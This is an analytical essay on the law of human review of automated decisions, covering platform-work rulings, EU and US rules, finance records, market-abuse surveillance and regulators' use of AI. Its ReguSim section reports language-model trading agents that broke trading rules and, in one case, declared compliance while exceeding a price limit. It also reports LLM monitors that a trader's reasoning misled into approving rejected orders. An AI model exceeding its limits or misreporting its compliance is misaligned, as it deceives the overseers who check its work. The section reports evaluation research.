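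### The Uber and Ola rulings

The best-known court rulings on whether people really took part in such decisions come from ride-hailing, where a company "deactivates" a driver's account instead of dismissing an employee. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three linked judgments in drivers' cases against Uber and Ola Cabs.

Uber had deactivated four of the drivers for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and Uber's protocols required the two risk team members who made the final decision to consider other facts as well. WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*, records that a lower court had accepted this as human intervention in 2021 because the two employees had to agree.

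The appeal court examined what the employees had actually done. For three of the drivers, Uber didn't explain how the employees had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anybody had contacted the drivers or heard their side. Uber's messages to them didn't specify what they had done wrong. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Krakow, and that the court had no examples or figures of drivers whose conversation with the team had led to the final decision. The court held that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a set of barristers that includes an adviser to the drivers' lawyer. The decisions were therefore solely automated and breached Article 22 of the GDPR.

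The remaining driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, which was enough to make real human involvement plausible.

Uber lost because it could not show that the employees in Krakow had read anything before clicking "confirm", though the court did not find that they had failed to. A second reviewer and a written protocol did not help, since neither proved that anyone had thought about a particular driver. Even an interview does not prove that a manager had an open mind, because the manager can listen politely and then follow the score. An employer that relies on the ruling should also be able to show what the employee said and how it affected the decision.

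The drivers also wanted to know how the software had judged them. Uber and Ola argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court found it disproportionate to refuse any explanation at all. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, that the companies had to name the factors they had considered and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. This applied to Ola's "fraud probability score", among other things. Biber (2024) reports in *Between Humans and Machines* that the court also treated assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers as automated decisions.

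Metikoš criticises the Dutch court for limiting this right to solely automated decisions, because an algorithm can also be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data-protection authority had granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was not solely automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, a bank that holds a proper hearing owes the trader less information about the surveillance score than a bank that dismisses the trader by algorithm alone. The final AI Act, adopted after Metikoš wrote, partly fills this gap with a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but those rules apply only from the end of 2027.

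The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a case record by the EU's agency for working conditions.

Three years later, on 17 August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber a much larger sum, just under €825 million, for the same practices, over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority that received the original complaint, attributes the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently deactivated them for low ratings. Uber disputes this. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch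 regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, and it will appeal.

If the decision stands, its finding on temporary suspensions should worry employers most. The authority treated these suspensions as significant because a driver who can't log in earns nothing. The trader would normally stay on full pay during a suspension, so the bank has a better argument than Uber. That argument weakens if the suspension lasts through the period when the trader would have earned most of the year's bonus.

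### Six days to answer

Italy's data-protection authority examined a disciplinary procedure in more detail. Sebastian Galassi, a food courier, died after a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while working for Foodinho, the Italian company of the delivery group Glovo. The system then sent his account a standard deactivation message. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority's decision, sets out Foodinho's explanation. An employee had disabled the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and the message went out automatically. It was sent by mistake, since Galassi had not broken any terms. The employee had to choose a reason from a fixed list in the system and chose "other" because death was not listed.

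According to this account, a person made the decision for a good reason, but nobody wrote the message. A bank can make a similar mistake on a smaller scale if its managers decide each case carefully but then let software choose the paragraph that explains the decision.

In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 courier accounts and blocked 53,861. When it suspected fraud or another serious breach, it suspended the account and emailed the courier, who had six days to reply. Staff read any reply and either restored the account or ended the relationship. If the courier did not reply, Foodinho sent a termination letter. A courier who was in hospital for those six days could lose the work without anyone hearing a defence. Blocks were usually for an expired document or cash that the courier had not yet paid in, and they began with an automated notice. A person became involved only when the courier sent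 the missing papers.

The authority fined Foodinho €5 million. Eurofound (2024) lists the standardised messages among the practices at issue, and the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, records a breach of Article 22(3), which requires safeguards for people subject to automated decisions. Garante Privacy had already fined the company in 2021. In that decision, it accepted that Foodinho needed automated processing to perform its contracts with couriers, but found that the company had not put these safeguards in place. An employer can therefore qualify for an exception to the ban on automated decisions and still break the law by failing to provide the required safeguards.

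The investigation also shows how hard a score can be to contest. Foodinho rated couriers on four measures. In Florence, deliveries made counted for 45%, customer feedback for 33%, work at busy times for 17% and missed shifts for 5%. Foodinho then rescaled the results across all couriers in the city, so if the lowest courier had 4 points out of 5 and the highest had 5, the one with 4 received a zero. That courier could check every delivery and find no error, because the zero came from a comparison with other couriers. A bank that ranks its traders by misconduct risk has the same problem, since someone will rank highest even in a year when all of them behave well.

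### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, sets stricter rules for companies that organise work through an app or website at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It protects self-employed people as well as employees against unfair algorithmic management. It contains the most detailed EU rules on discipline by algorithm, but it does not cover an ordinary bank.

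Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, and any other decision that harms them as much. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for consent or contracts. It also clearly covers the temporary suspensions that Uber and the Dutch authority disagree about.

Workers have further rights even when a person did take the decision, because the directive also covers systems that only "support" decisions.

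- They can ask for an explanation of any such decision, and for a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss it.
- They must receive written reasons if the platform restricts, suspends or closes the account, refuses to pay for work or changes their contractual status. The reasons must arrive no later than the day the decision takes effect.
- They can request a review. The platform must reply in writing, precisely and with adequate reasons, within two weeks.
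- If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation.

A platform therefore gains little by adding a token reviewer, since it must give the worker reasons and a review either way. This answers Metikoš's objection, but only for platform work.

The deadlines can conflict. The platform must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". If a courier asks for a review ten days after losing the account, the platform has until day 24 to reply, but on a literal reading it should have corrected the decision by day 14.

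The directive also protects the people who oversee these systems. They need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this job. The GDPR gives similar protection to data-protection officers but not to ordinary reviewers. The addition is sensible because a manager could easily see an employee who restores many accounts as performing poorly, since this takes up the platform's time and may let some fraudsters back in. The wording covers people who oversee and evaluate the systems, but it is less clear whether it also covers an employee who only takes individual decisions under Article 10(5). That article also does not require the human decision to be "meaningful", so a court will probably have to decide how much thought is required.

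Other provisions would be impossible to apply to a bank. Platforms may not use their monitoring systems to process data about workers' private conversations, whereas financial regulators expect banks to search traders' chats. The directive also leaves national disciplinary and dismissal procedures unchanged. Data-protection authorities enforce the rules on algorithms and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

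EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In late November, Human Rights Watch found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had admitted that France would be late. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but in the meantime a courier in Berlin generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. The courier can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, though it has exceptions and the meaning of "solely" in it is disputed.

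### The United States

Most private US employers may dismiss an employee at any time without giving a reason, as long as the actual reason isn't an illegal one such as race. So they don't have to hold a hearing, and no general federal law requires a human to make the decision. Many public employees have stronger rights. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a public employee with a right to keep the job must get notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before being dismissed.

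Some states are adding rules on automated decisions. The law firm Littler says California's privacy agency has made the strictest ones for employers. They apply from 1 January 2027, mainly to medium-sized and large businesses. An employer that uses automated technology for significant decisions about staff without meaningful human involvement must assess the risks, tell staff beforehand and give them access to information about how it used the technology. In some cases it must also let them opt out.

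An employer can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that the business must describe how to appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Other exceptions cover hiring and the allocation of work and pay, but not dismissal, so most employers that dismiss staff by algorithm will probably offer the human appeal.

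Like human intervention under UK law, this appeal comes only after the employee has lost the job. The employee also has to know about it and make the effort to use it, so the reviewer sees only the cases of people who complain. But the exception gives many employees in California an appeal they would not otherwise have.

California's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which, according to National Law Review, means using the output without human involvement. An employer can therefore avoid the rules by involving a person, which creates the same temptation as in Europe to appoint a token reviewer.

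California's "No Robo Bosses Act" would have gone further, barring employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers and requiring a human review. The state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He considered its restrictions too broad and wanted to see first how well the privacy agency's rules worked.

Colorado has scaled back its plans to regulate AI. A broad AI law passed in 2024 was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but on 14 May 2026, after long criticism from industry, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189 (Byte Back, 2026). The new law drops many procedural duties, including impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so neither version applied at the start of December 2026. The state's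 attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

The new law is broader than California's rules in one respect. It covers technology that "materially influences" a major employment decision, so a misconduct score could fall under it even if a manager makes the final choice. According to Argento, Gordon and Wang, employers must give clear notice, follow a set process for adverse decisions that includes human review, and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an employee who loses a job without the required review can complain to the state but can't sue under the act.

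### Records that outlast the job

In finance, the rules often require a firm to pass on its account of why an employee was dismissed, to stop people with a history of misconduct from simply moving to another firm. If the dismissal was based on an AI error, that account can also hurt an innocent person's chances of being hired elsewhere. In most other industries, a wrongly dismissed employee can at least apply for jobs without the new employer having already received the old one's account.

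A US brokerage must file Form U5 within 30 days after a registered employee leaves. If it dismissed the employee, it must state why. A brokerage that wants to hire the person must review the form, and investors can see some of its contents in BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database.

The form also asks whether the employee left while under internal review for fraud or for breaking investment-related rules, and a review is much weaker than a finding. Suppose an AI alert leads a New York brokerage to open such a review on Monday, and the broker, who doesn't know about it, resigns on Wednesday to join a competitor. The firm may have to answer "yes" before anyone has read the messages. It should update the form if it later clears the broker, but by then the new employer may have withdrawn its offer.

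FINRA's Rule 4530 separately requires a firm to tell the regulator about certain events, such as when it suspends or dismisses an employee as discipline, or withholds more than $2,500 of pay. The firm must also report certain serious or repeated violations within 30 days after it has concluded, or "reasonably should have concluded", that they took place. This wording creates a risk for firms with large surveillance systems. If software flagged a broker forty times and nobody reviewed the alerts, FINRA may argue that the firm should have reached a conclusion long ago. But if the firm treats the alerts as proof, it may report an innocent person. The safest way to avoid both mistakes is to investigate alerts promptly.

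UK firms use regulatory references. Before a bank hires someone for a senior or otherwise sensitive role, including many trading jobs, it must ask the person's employers from the past six years about their conduct and fitness. A former employer must disclose any breach of the conduct rules that led to formal disciplinary action in that period, and must send an update if it later learns something that would have changed the reference. Since 1 September 2026, the FCA's conduct rules have also covered serious bullying and harassment at firms other than banks, so more references may depend on how a person or an AI model interpreted the tone of a chat.

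The UK system handles unfinished cases more cautiously than Form U5. A firm doesn't have to pass on allegations it hasn't properly verified, for instance when an employee resigns halfway through a disciplinary process. The FCA also tells firms that fairness will normally require them to have let the employee comment on the information, although they needn't show the employee the reference itself.

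A person's chances of correcting a mistake depend heavily on where they worked. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed a former insurance salesman to claim damages for a careless reference that called him dishonest. The company had failed to check its facts but had not acted out of malice. The trader could make the same argument against a London bank that copied "disclosed inside information" from an AI summary into a reference. In New York the equivalent claim would probably fail. In *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), the state's highest court held that an employee can't sue for defamation over statements on Form U5, even false and malicious ones, because regulators need firms to report freely. The broker would have to ask an arbitration panel to remove the wording.

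A bank should therefore check a U5 or a reference more strictly than an internal case note. The person who signs it should be able to trace each statement to the original message, and should include only what the disciplinary panel found. If the panel found only that the trader had been careless on a work chat, "dismissed after an insider-dealing investigation" would be true but misleading, and few banks would hire the trader after reading it.

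## How far may AI go in judging market conduct?

A disciplinary panel judges an employee of the bank. Market-conduct rules also require the bank to judge its clients' trades, and the FCA judges how well it does this.

### From a pattern to abuse

Suppose a client of the bank wants to buy 5,000 shares in a small company. The client first places orders to sell 60,000 shares slightly above the market price. Other traders see the orders, expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. The client then buys the 5,000 shares at the lower price and cancels the sell orders two seconds later. This is spoofing, and software can recognise it from the size of the cancelled orders, the small purchase on the other side and the short time between them.

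Spoofers and market makers both cancel most of their orders, but for different reasons. A market maker earns its living by constantly offering to buy and sell, and it has to update its prices whenever the market moves. US commodities law defines spoofing partly by the intent to cancel. EU law focuses more on whether an order gives a misleading signal, but a trader who had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice has a defence. Under either law, the order data alone may not be enough to decide a case. An analyst would also want to see the client's instructions, the settings of any trading algorithm, and whether the same thing happened on other days.

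Ownership matters most for wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a share look popular. Two accounts that pass 10,000 shares back and forth may belong to one investor or to two funds that disagree about the company. A bank knows its own client but usually can't see who took the other side of an exchange trade. A regulator can often find out, because transaction reports identify buyers and sellers.

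Communications surveillance supplies some of the missing context, since people sometimes write down what they intend. It also creates new ambiguities, such as what the trader meant by holding "that" over the weekend. And if the two friends had moved to a private app, the bank would not have seen their messages.

Some developers build this uncertainty into their systems. *AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026) describes software that looks for periods when a share's returns, volatility and public attention are all unusual. The software found 233 such periods for 24 shares in 2024, and it breaks down each score so that an analyst can see what contributed to it. Neela calls this "triage rather than accusation", which is the right description because nobody has established how many of the 233 periods involved manipulation. The attention data were also constructed stand-ins for real signals, so the figures do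 little more than demonstrate the method.

No analyst, however good, can judge trades that never reach the surveillance system. Regulators have fined firms for surveillance failures without having to prove that a particular trade was abusive. In March 2024, two US authorities fined JPMorgan about $348 million for gaps in its trade surveillance. The OCC found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues. In 2022, the FCA fined Citigroup's London brokerage £12.6 million after the firm took 18 months to assess which kinds of market abuse it needed to look for.

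### "An appropriate level of human analysis"

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) sets out the EU's detailed rules. The UK kept them after Brexit, and the FCA Handbook still requires human analysis. The regulation requires trading venues, and firms that professionally arrange or execute trades, to monitor every order, including those later changed or cancelled. Their systems must produce alerts for further analysis.

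Article 3(4) requires "an appropriate level of human analysis" in monitoring, detecting and identifying suspicious orders and trades. Trading venues must also include this analysis in their work to prevent abuse. The preamble says that staff must have appropriate training and that the process will probably need some automation. The regulation does not define "appropriate".

The duty applies to a firm's arrangements as a whole, whereas the ICO applies its test of human involvement to each decision about a person. A bank could therefore argue that software may close the weakest alerts if trained staff set the thresholds, investigate the remaining alerts and check a sample of the closures. The argument would fail if nobody read any alerts. The bank must also be ready to defend its choice, because the regulator can ask how automated its systems are and why that level of automation suits the size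 and nature of its business.

The limit on outsourcing is clearer. A firm may let another company in its group handle monitoring, detection and identification, but an outside provider may only analyse data and generate alerts. The firm remains fully responsible, must keep enough expertise to evaluate the provider, and must have direct access to all relevant information about how the alerts are generated. It may be unable to meet this last condition if the provider keeps its scoring method secret. An AI service that investigates alerts and decides whether they are suspicious also seems to go beyond what an outside provider may do. If the firm runs the same software itself, it can argue that it has delegated nothing, but it still needs the human analysis.

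A firm that reasonably suspects insider dealing or market manipulation must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) without delay. It has to assess each case, so it should not report every alert. It must base the report on facts and analysis, taking into account all the information available to it. On the form, the firm gives the name and position of the person in charge of submitting the report, the reasons for the suspicion and how the matter came to its attention.

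A description of the trading answers the question about reasons better than "Spoofing score 0.91" does. For example, the bank could write that the client cancelled orders for 60,000 shares two seconds after buying 5,000, and did much the same on nine other days. The bank can't wait for more examples to make the report more convincing, because the European Commission regards such delays as incompatible with the duty to report promptly. It may report old trades if later events make them look suspicious, but it has to explain the delay.

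The trader's case is less straightforward because a STOR concerns an order or a transaction, and so far the bank has only a message. If the friend's hedge fund sold the shares through the bank, the bank can report the sale. If the fund used another broker, the bank may never see a trade. It can still inform the FCA by other means, but it shouldn't let a language model write that the fund "appears to have sold" when the bank hasn't seen a trade.

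The ban on tipping off also prevents the bank from asking the suspected person for details to complete the form. The bank has to assess intent without hearing the person's explanation, which is a good reason not to reuse the report as a finding in a disciplinary case.

Article 3(8) requires firms to keep, for five years, a record of how they analysed suspicious orders and trades and why they did or did not submit a STOR. The US banking agencies don't expect this for money-laundering reports. According to the preamble, closed cases matter because several of them, each harmless alone, may together amount to a reasonable suspicion. The records won't help a firm spot such a pattern if its software closes 800 alerts with the same sentence, "activity consistent with client profile".

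The rule covers orders and trades that the firm has "examined". A bank might claim that an alert its software discarded within a second was never examined, so it need not record reasons. That would defeat the rule's purpose, because the bank could avoid documenting its weakest decisions by automating them. Storing the software's reasons, version and threshold for every closed alert is safer. The regulation also requires firms to describe the surveillance system and every change to it in writing, keep those descriptions for five years, and carry out an audit and internal review at least once a year.

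The EU has since extended the approach to crypto-assets. The preamble to the newer rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) again calls for human analysis by trained staff. It adds that firms should record who accesses alerts, to ensure that the alerts are used only to detect market abuse. Routinely forwarding alerts to human resources would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

### The American rule starts with the supervisor

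FINRA Rule 3110 requires a brokerage to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The firm must assign each registered employee to a supervisor. A registered principal, a manager qualified to supervise, reviews transactions and communications and documents the review in writing.

The principal does not have to read everything, because the firm may select messages and trades according to risk, with help from software. But under FINRA's notes to the rule, merely opening a communication is not sufficient review. Evidence of a communications review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and what the firm did about any significant problem. A principal may delegate some of the reading but remains responsible for it. None of these provisions makes a language model a registered principal, so a firm that uses a model to read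 messages still needs a person who can answer for how the model reads them.

If a trade may involve insider dealing or manipulation, the firm must promptly investigate whether a violation occurred. Firms with investment-banking business also send signed reports on these investigations to FINRA after each quarter in which they open one. A European firm can report its suspicion to the regulator and leave the rest to the authorities, while an American firm has to try to reach a finding itself, which leaves more for a person to judge. But Rule 3110 doesn't expressly require reviewers to give reasons for each message they clear, so it produces a thinner record of innocent cases than the EU rule does.

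### Can language models tell which trade is abusive?

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as both traders and monitors. Most of its results come from four models run in September and October 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The monitoring test contains 900 artificial trades, half of them manipulative. The manipulative trades follow five patterns: wash trading, spoofing, churning (repeated buying and selling with little net change), marking the close (placing large trades near the end of a period) and pump-and-dump (pushing up a price and then selling). Each model sees one marked trade with up to four trades on either side, and must judge only the marked one. The researchers compared the models with fixed rules and with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, trained on 900 other labelled trades.

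| Detector | Flags that were right | Manipulative trades found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 70.9% |
| Claude Fable | 75.1% | 75.3% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | 76.7% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% | 60.6% |
| Fixed rules | 79.7% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

The figures are averages over 45 combinations of pattern, difficulty and market. Kimi found nearly all the manipulation, but about two in five of the trades it flagged were innocent. Claude Fable raised fewer false alarms but missed a quarter of the manipulative trades. All four models did fairly well on spoofing, where the word "cancelled" appears in the data. Three scored below 46% on pump-and-dump, which is hard to recognise from nine trades.

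The simple detector's win is less impressive than it looks because its training examples came from the same generator as the test, and that generator produces telltale patterns. For instance, its manipulative trades that mark the close always involve 800 shares, which would not be true of real manipulation. The language models had no labelled examples, and some labels depended on information outside the window, such as where a trading period ended. The result is still a good reason for a bank to try a cheap trained model on its own cases before paying for a large language model.

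Some of the errors would matter a great deal in an investigation. The monitors sometimes treated suspicious trades nearby as evidence against an innocent one. In one example, an account buys 29 shares and then sells 39, while another repeatedly buys and sells 300 at a time. Kimi and DeepSeek flagged the small purchase as wash trading, but Astra and Claude Fable correctly cleared it. Luo and colleagues base their account of this error mainly on selected cases with older models, so nobody knows how common it is. A person who reads only the model's summary would probably repeat the error.

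The models also relied on account names. When the researchers replaced names that hinted at the holder's role with neutral ones, F1 fell by 8 to 18 percentage points, although the trades were the same. A label such as "client under review" might affect a bank's system similarly, so that an earlier suspicion could count as evidence for a new one. Rewriting and reordering the instructions, with the evidence unchanged, also changed Claude Fable's F1, lowering it by about 8 points in one version and raising it by about 2 in another.

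A separate experiment tested whether a trader's explanation misleads a monitor. It used 256 orders that an older DeepSeek model had submitted in a simulated market. Software with fixed rules had accepted half of them and rejected the other half, for example because the trader didn't have enough shares. Four models acted as monitors. They received the order, the rules and the state of the account, and had to decide whether the order was acceptable. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 rejected orders. It approved 19 when it also received the trader's reasoning, but only 2 when it was then instructed to check each claim against the account data. Neither change clearly affected the other three models, which still approved between 13% and 17% of the rejected orders with the checking instruction.

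As traders, the models had to obey rules such as a 10% limit on daily price moves. In one example, the older DeepSeek model noted that a share had risen by 15.4%, "far exceeding" the limit, but placed the order anyway and declared that it complied. The software blocked the order. Among the newer models, between 9% and 19% of submitted orders broke a rule or exceeded what the account allowed, although Astra's figure was low partly because it placed no orders in many sessions. A firm that uses trading agents therefore can't treat an agent's own statement of compliance as evidence. A fixed check is better where the rule is precise enough to write one, but nobody can write one for a standard such as "legitimate reasons".

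### The regulator's machines

The FCA plans to become an "agentic regulator", as Rusu announced in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*, the FCA wants to automate more of its supervision, analyse what firms do and intervene faster. The plan follows a recommendation of the Mills Review and also reflects the FCA's workload. The FCA oversees the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, and PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* reports that about 60,000 more businesses will come under its anti-money-laundering supervision.

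The FCA's "market first responder" agent, meant for around 9,000 small firms, is still in development. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (June 2026), FCA chief executive Rathi described the plan as using agentic AI and a billion rows of data a day "alongside our supervisory judgement" to tackle market abuse faster. He did not specify what the agent may do before a supervisor becomes involved. It could rank firms for attention, ask a firm a question or propose a restriction, which are very different powers. In October he was somewhat more specific about case reviews. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), agents could help staff review cases and identify gaps in intelligence, while difficult judgments would remain with human specialists. How much this limits the agents depends largely on who decides which judgments are difficult.

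For cases that lead to a formal penalty, the law already provides a partial answer, which is that an AI alert could start the case but not decide it. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the people who decide to issue a warning notice must include somebody who was not directly involved in establishing the evidence. In contested enforcement cases, a committee separate from the investigators normally makes that decision, and the firm can then take the matter to an independent tribunal.

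The protection is weaker for quick interventions. The FCA can impose restrictions on a firm immediately if it considers this necessary, and the firm has to challenge them while they are in force. It can also invite a firm to accept restrictions voluntarily. A small broker may agree within a day because it fears something worse, and no committee or tribunal will test the alert that prompted the invitation. The National Law Review notes a related concern in the Mills Review, which calls for the FCA to calibrate its tolerances so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage competition or reasonable risk-taking.

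FINRA has more experience with automated surveillance. It processes hundreds of billions of market events on a busy day and has used deep learning to look for manipulation since the early 2020s. Its staff investigate the alerts. If they want to bring charges, an office that took no part in the investigation must authorise the complaint. A hearing panel decides contested cases, and the firm or broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission and finally to a federal court. These stages make it unlikely that FINRA would punish anyone because of an alert alone, but they don't show which alerts staff closed or how often the models flag the wrong firms.

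### Where practitioners would automate

The most detailed account of how regulators' staff view such tools comes from outside finance. In *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners in the EU who deal with deceptive web design, such as fake countdown timers or cookie banners without a "reject" button. Most worked for consumer-protection or data-protection agencies.

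They saw the greatest use for automation at the start of a case. Software can visit thousands of websites, take screenshots and pick out those that deserve a closer look. A wrong flag does little harm then, because somebody will investigate before the agency acts. But they all wanted people to remain in charge of deciding whether a site has broken the law. A scan can show that a shop displays "only two left", but the investigator needs the shop's stock records to check whether this is true. A surveillance alert has the same weakness when it shows a cancelled order but not the reason for it.

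Evidence also has to withstand challenge in court. The practitioners wanted a "chain of proof" from the first screenshot to the decision, with records of when and how the agency collected each item. Rossi and Parkin found that the tools academics had built often didn't record the time. Some participants distrusted language models because they had seen the models report problems that didn't exist, but one was surprised that a model found more possible violations than the staff had.

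The interviews took place in early 2025, so the doubts about accuracy are partly out of date. The nine interviewees work on websites, and their views cannot be taken as those of market regulators. But they will still need evidence that a company can inspect and challenge, whichever model they use. Better models also will not solve a problem that one of them raised: agencies may pursue the practices for which it is easy to build a tool and overlook others that do more harm. In financial markets, that could mean many spoofing cases, since cancelled orders are easy to count, and few cases about unsuitable advice given over the telephone.

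The UK's competition authority plans to use AI agents to detect harm to consumers and has a laboratory that simulates purchases and captures evidence. It says technology "complements, rather than replaces" its legal and economic analysis, according to the National Law Review.

### Insurance examinations

US states conduct market-conduct examinations of insurers, checking how companies sell policies, set prices and handle claims. Under a model law that many states follow, mishandling a claim becomes an unfair practice if the insurer does it knowingly or so often that it amounts to a general business practice. Examiners usually draw a sample of files. The handbook of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, uses a benchmark error rate of 7% for claims and 10% for most other practices.

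AI could read every file, which would remove the uncertainty of a small sample but introduce errors of its own. If 4% of files contain errors and the system flags all of them, but also wrongly flags one in twenty of the correct files, the insurer will appear to have an error rate of almost 9%. An examiner would have to check a random sample of the system's judgments before comparing the total with the benchmark.

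The commissioners have so far concentrated on the insurers' AI. In their model bulletin of December 2023, which about half the states have adopted, they expect an insurer to have a written programme for using AI responsibly. Decisions that affect consumers must comply with insurance law whether a person or a machine makes them. How strict the controls should be depends partly on the possible harm and on how much people are involved in the final decision. During an examination, the regulator may ask for the programme, test results and contracts with AI vendors.

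An NAIC working group drafted an evaluation tool in 2025 to make such requests more uniform. Its four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data those systems use. An examiner can start with the first part and ask for the others only if the answers suggest a risk to consumers. Twelve states agreed to test the tool with insurers in 2026 so that the commissioners could revise it before wider use.

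An insurer's answers won't show whether its human reviewers merely approve the model's output, so the examiner should check those answers against actual claim files. If the insurer says that people make the final decision, the files should include cases in which an adjuster paid more than the model suggested and explained why.

### How much should a flag count for?

The best argument for wider automation is the amount of data. A person reading one row per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to read the billion rows that the FCA handles in a day. Without machines, nobody would look at most of this data. That would favour large-scale manipulators over their victims, and small firms that no supervisor has time to visit over their honest competitors. Human selection isn't neutral either, because regulators often follow complaints and press coverage.

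AI flags raise a due process objection because they can harm a firm long before anyone makes a finding. The firm has to hire lawyers, its bank may become nervous, and clients may leave if they hear of an investigation. In the Indian case against a JPMorgan unit, a trading ban came six days after the alert. A company can't invoke Article 22 of the GDPR. It may not even know that a machine selected it, in which case it can't point out that the model misclassified a market maker's ordinary cancellations as spoofing.

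Publishing the model's thresholds would help honest firms understand it, but would also let manipulators work out how many orders they can safely cancel. The regulator can avoid this dilemma by disclosing the evidence instead. To defend itself, a firm needs to know which trades look suspicious, what rule they may have broken and what else the regulator has considered, but it doesn't need to know the score. Supervisors don't yet have a case if they can't explain this without referring to the score.

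The strength of the objection also depends on what the AI does after it flags a problem. Suppose the FCA's agent detects that a small broker has reported its prices in pence instead of pounds. It could write to the broker automatically, since the broker can check the claim within minutes and either correct the reports or reply that the agent is wrong. But if the agent uses the same data to flag the broker for manipulating the price of a share, a supervisor should examine the orders, find out who owned the accounts and ask for an explanation before restricting the business. The supervisor should do the same before a "voluntary" restriction, because the broker will lose the same clients whether or not it signed an agreement.

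## How often do human reviewers catch an AI system's errors?

A supervisor who examines a broker's orders before restricting its business protects the broker only by noticing when the AI agent is wrong. The same is true of the analyst who reads the trader's chat and the officer who approves a suspicion report. How many errors they miss depends on their skill and on how rare real misconduct is.

### Why most alerts are false

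Suppose a bank's software scans 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 show misconduct. If the software flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, it produces 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. The vendor could truthfully advertise the software as 99% accurate, although fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct.

An analyst then reviews every alert, confirms 95% of the correct ones and mistakenly confirms 5% of the false ones. Even with a reviewer this accurate, the bank ends up with about 86 confirmed messages that involve misconduct and 500 that don't, so roughly six in seven confirmed messages are harmless.

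Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds that a random message is guilty are about 1 to 10,000. A guilty message is 90 times as likely as an innocent one to set off an alert (90% against 1%), and the analyst is 19 times as likely to confirm a correct alert as a false one (95% against 5%). Since 90 × 19 = 1,710, the odds after both steps are 1,710 to 10,000, or about 1 to 6.

Better detection software would help the bank more than a slightly better analyst. If the software flagged only 0.1% of innocent messages, the same analyst would wrongly uphold about 50 of those alerts instead of 500, and would have 9,000 fewer alerts to read. To get down to 50 with the current software, the analyst would have to make a tenth as many mistakes on false alerts.

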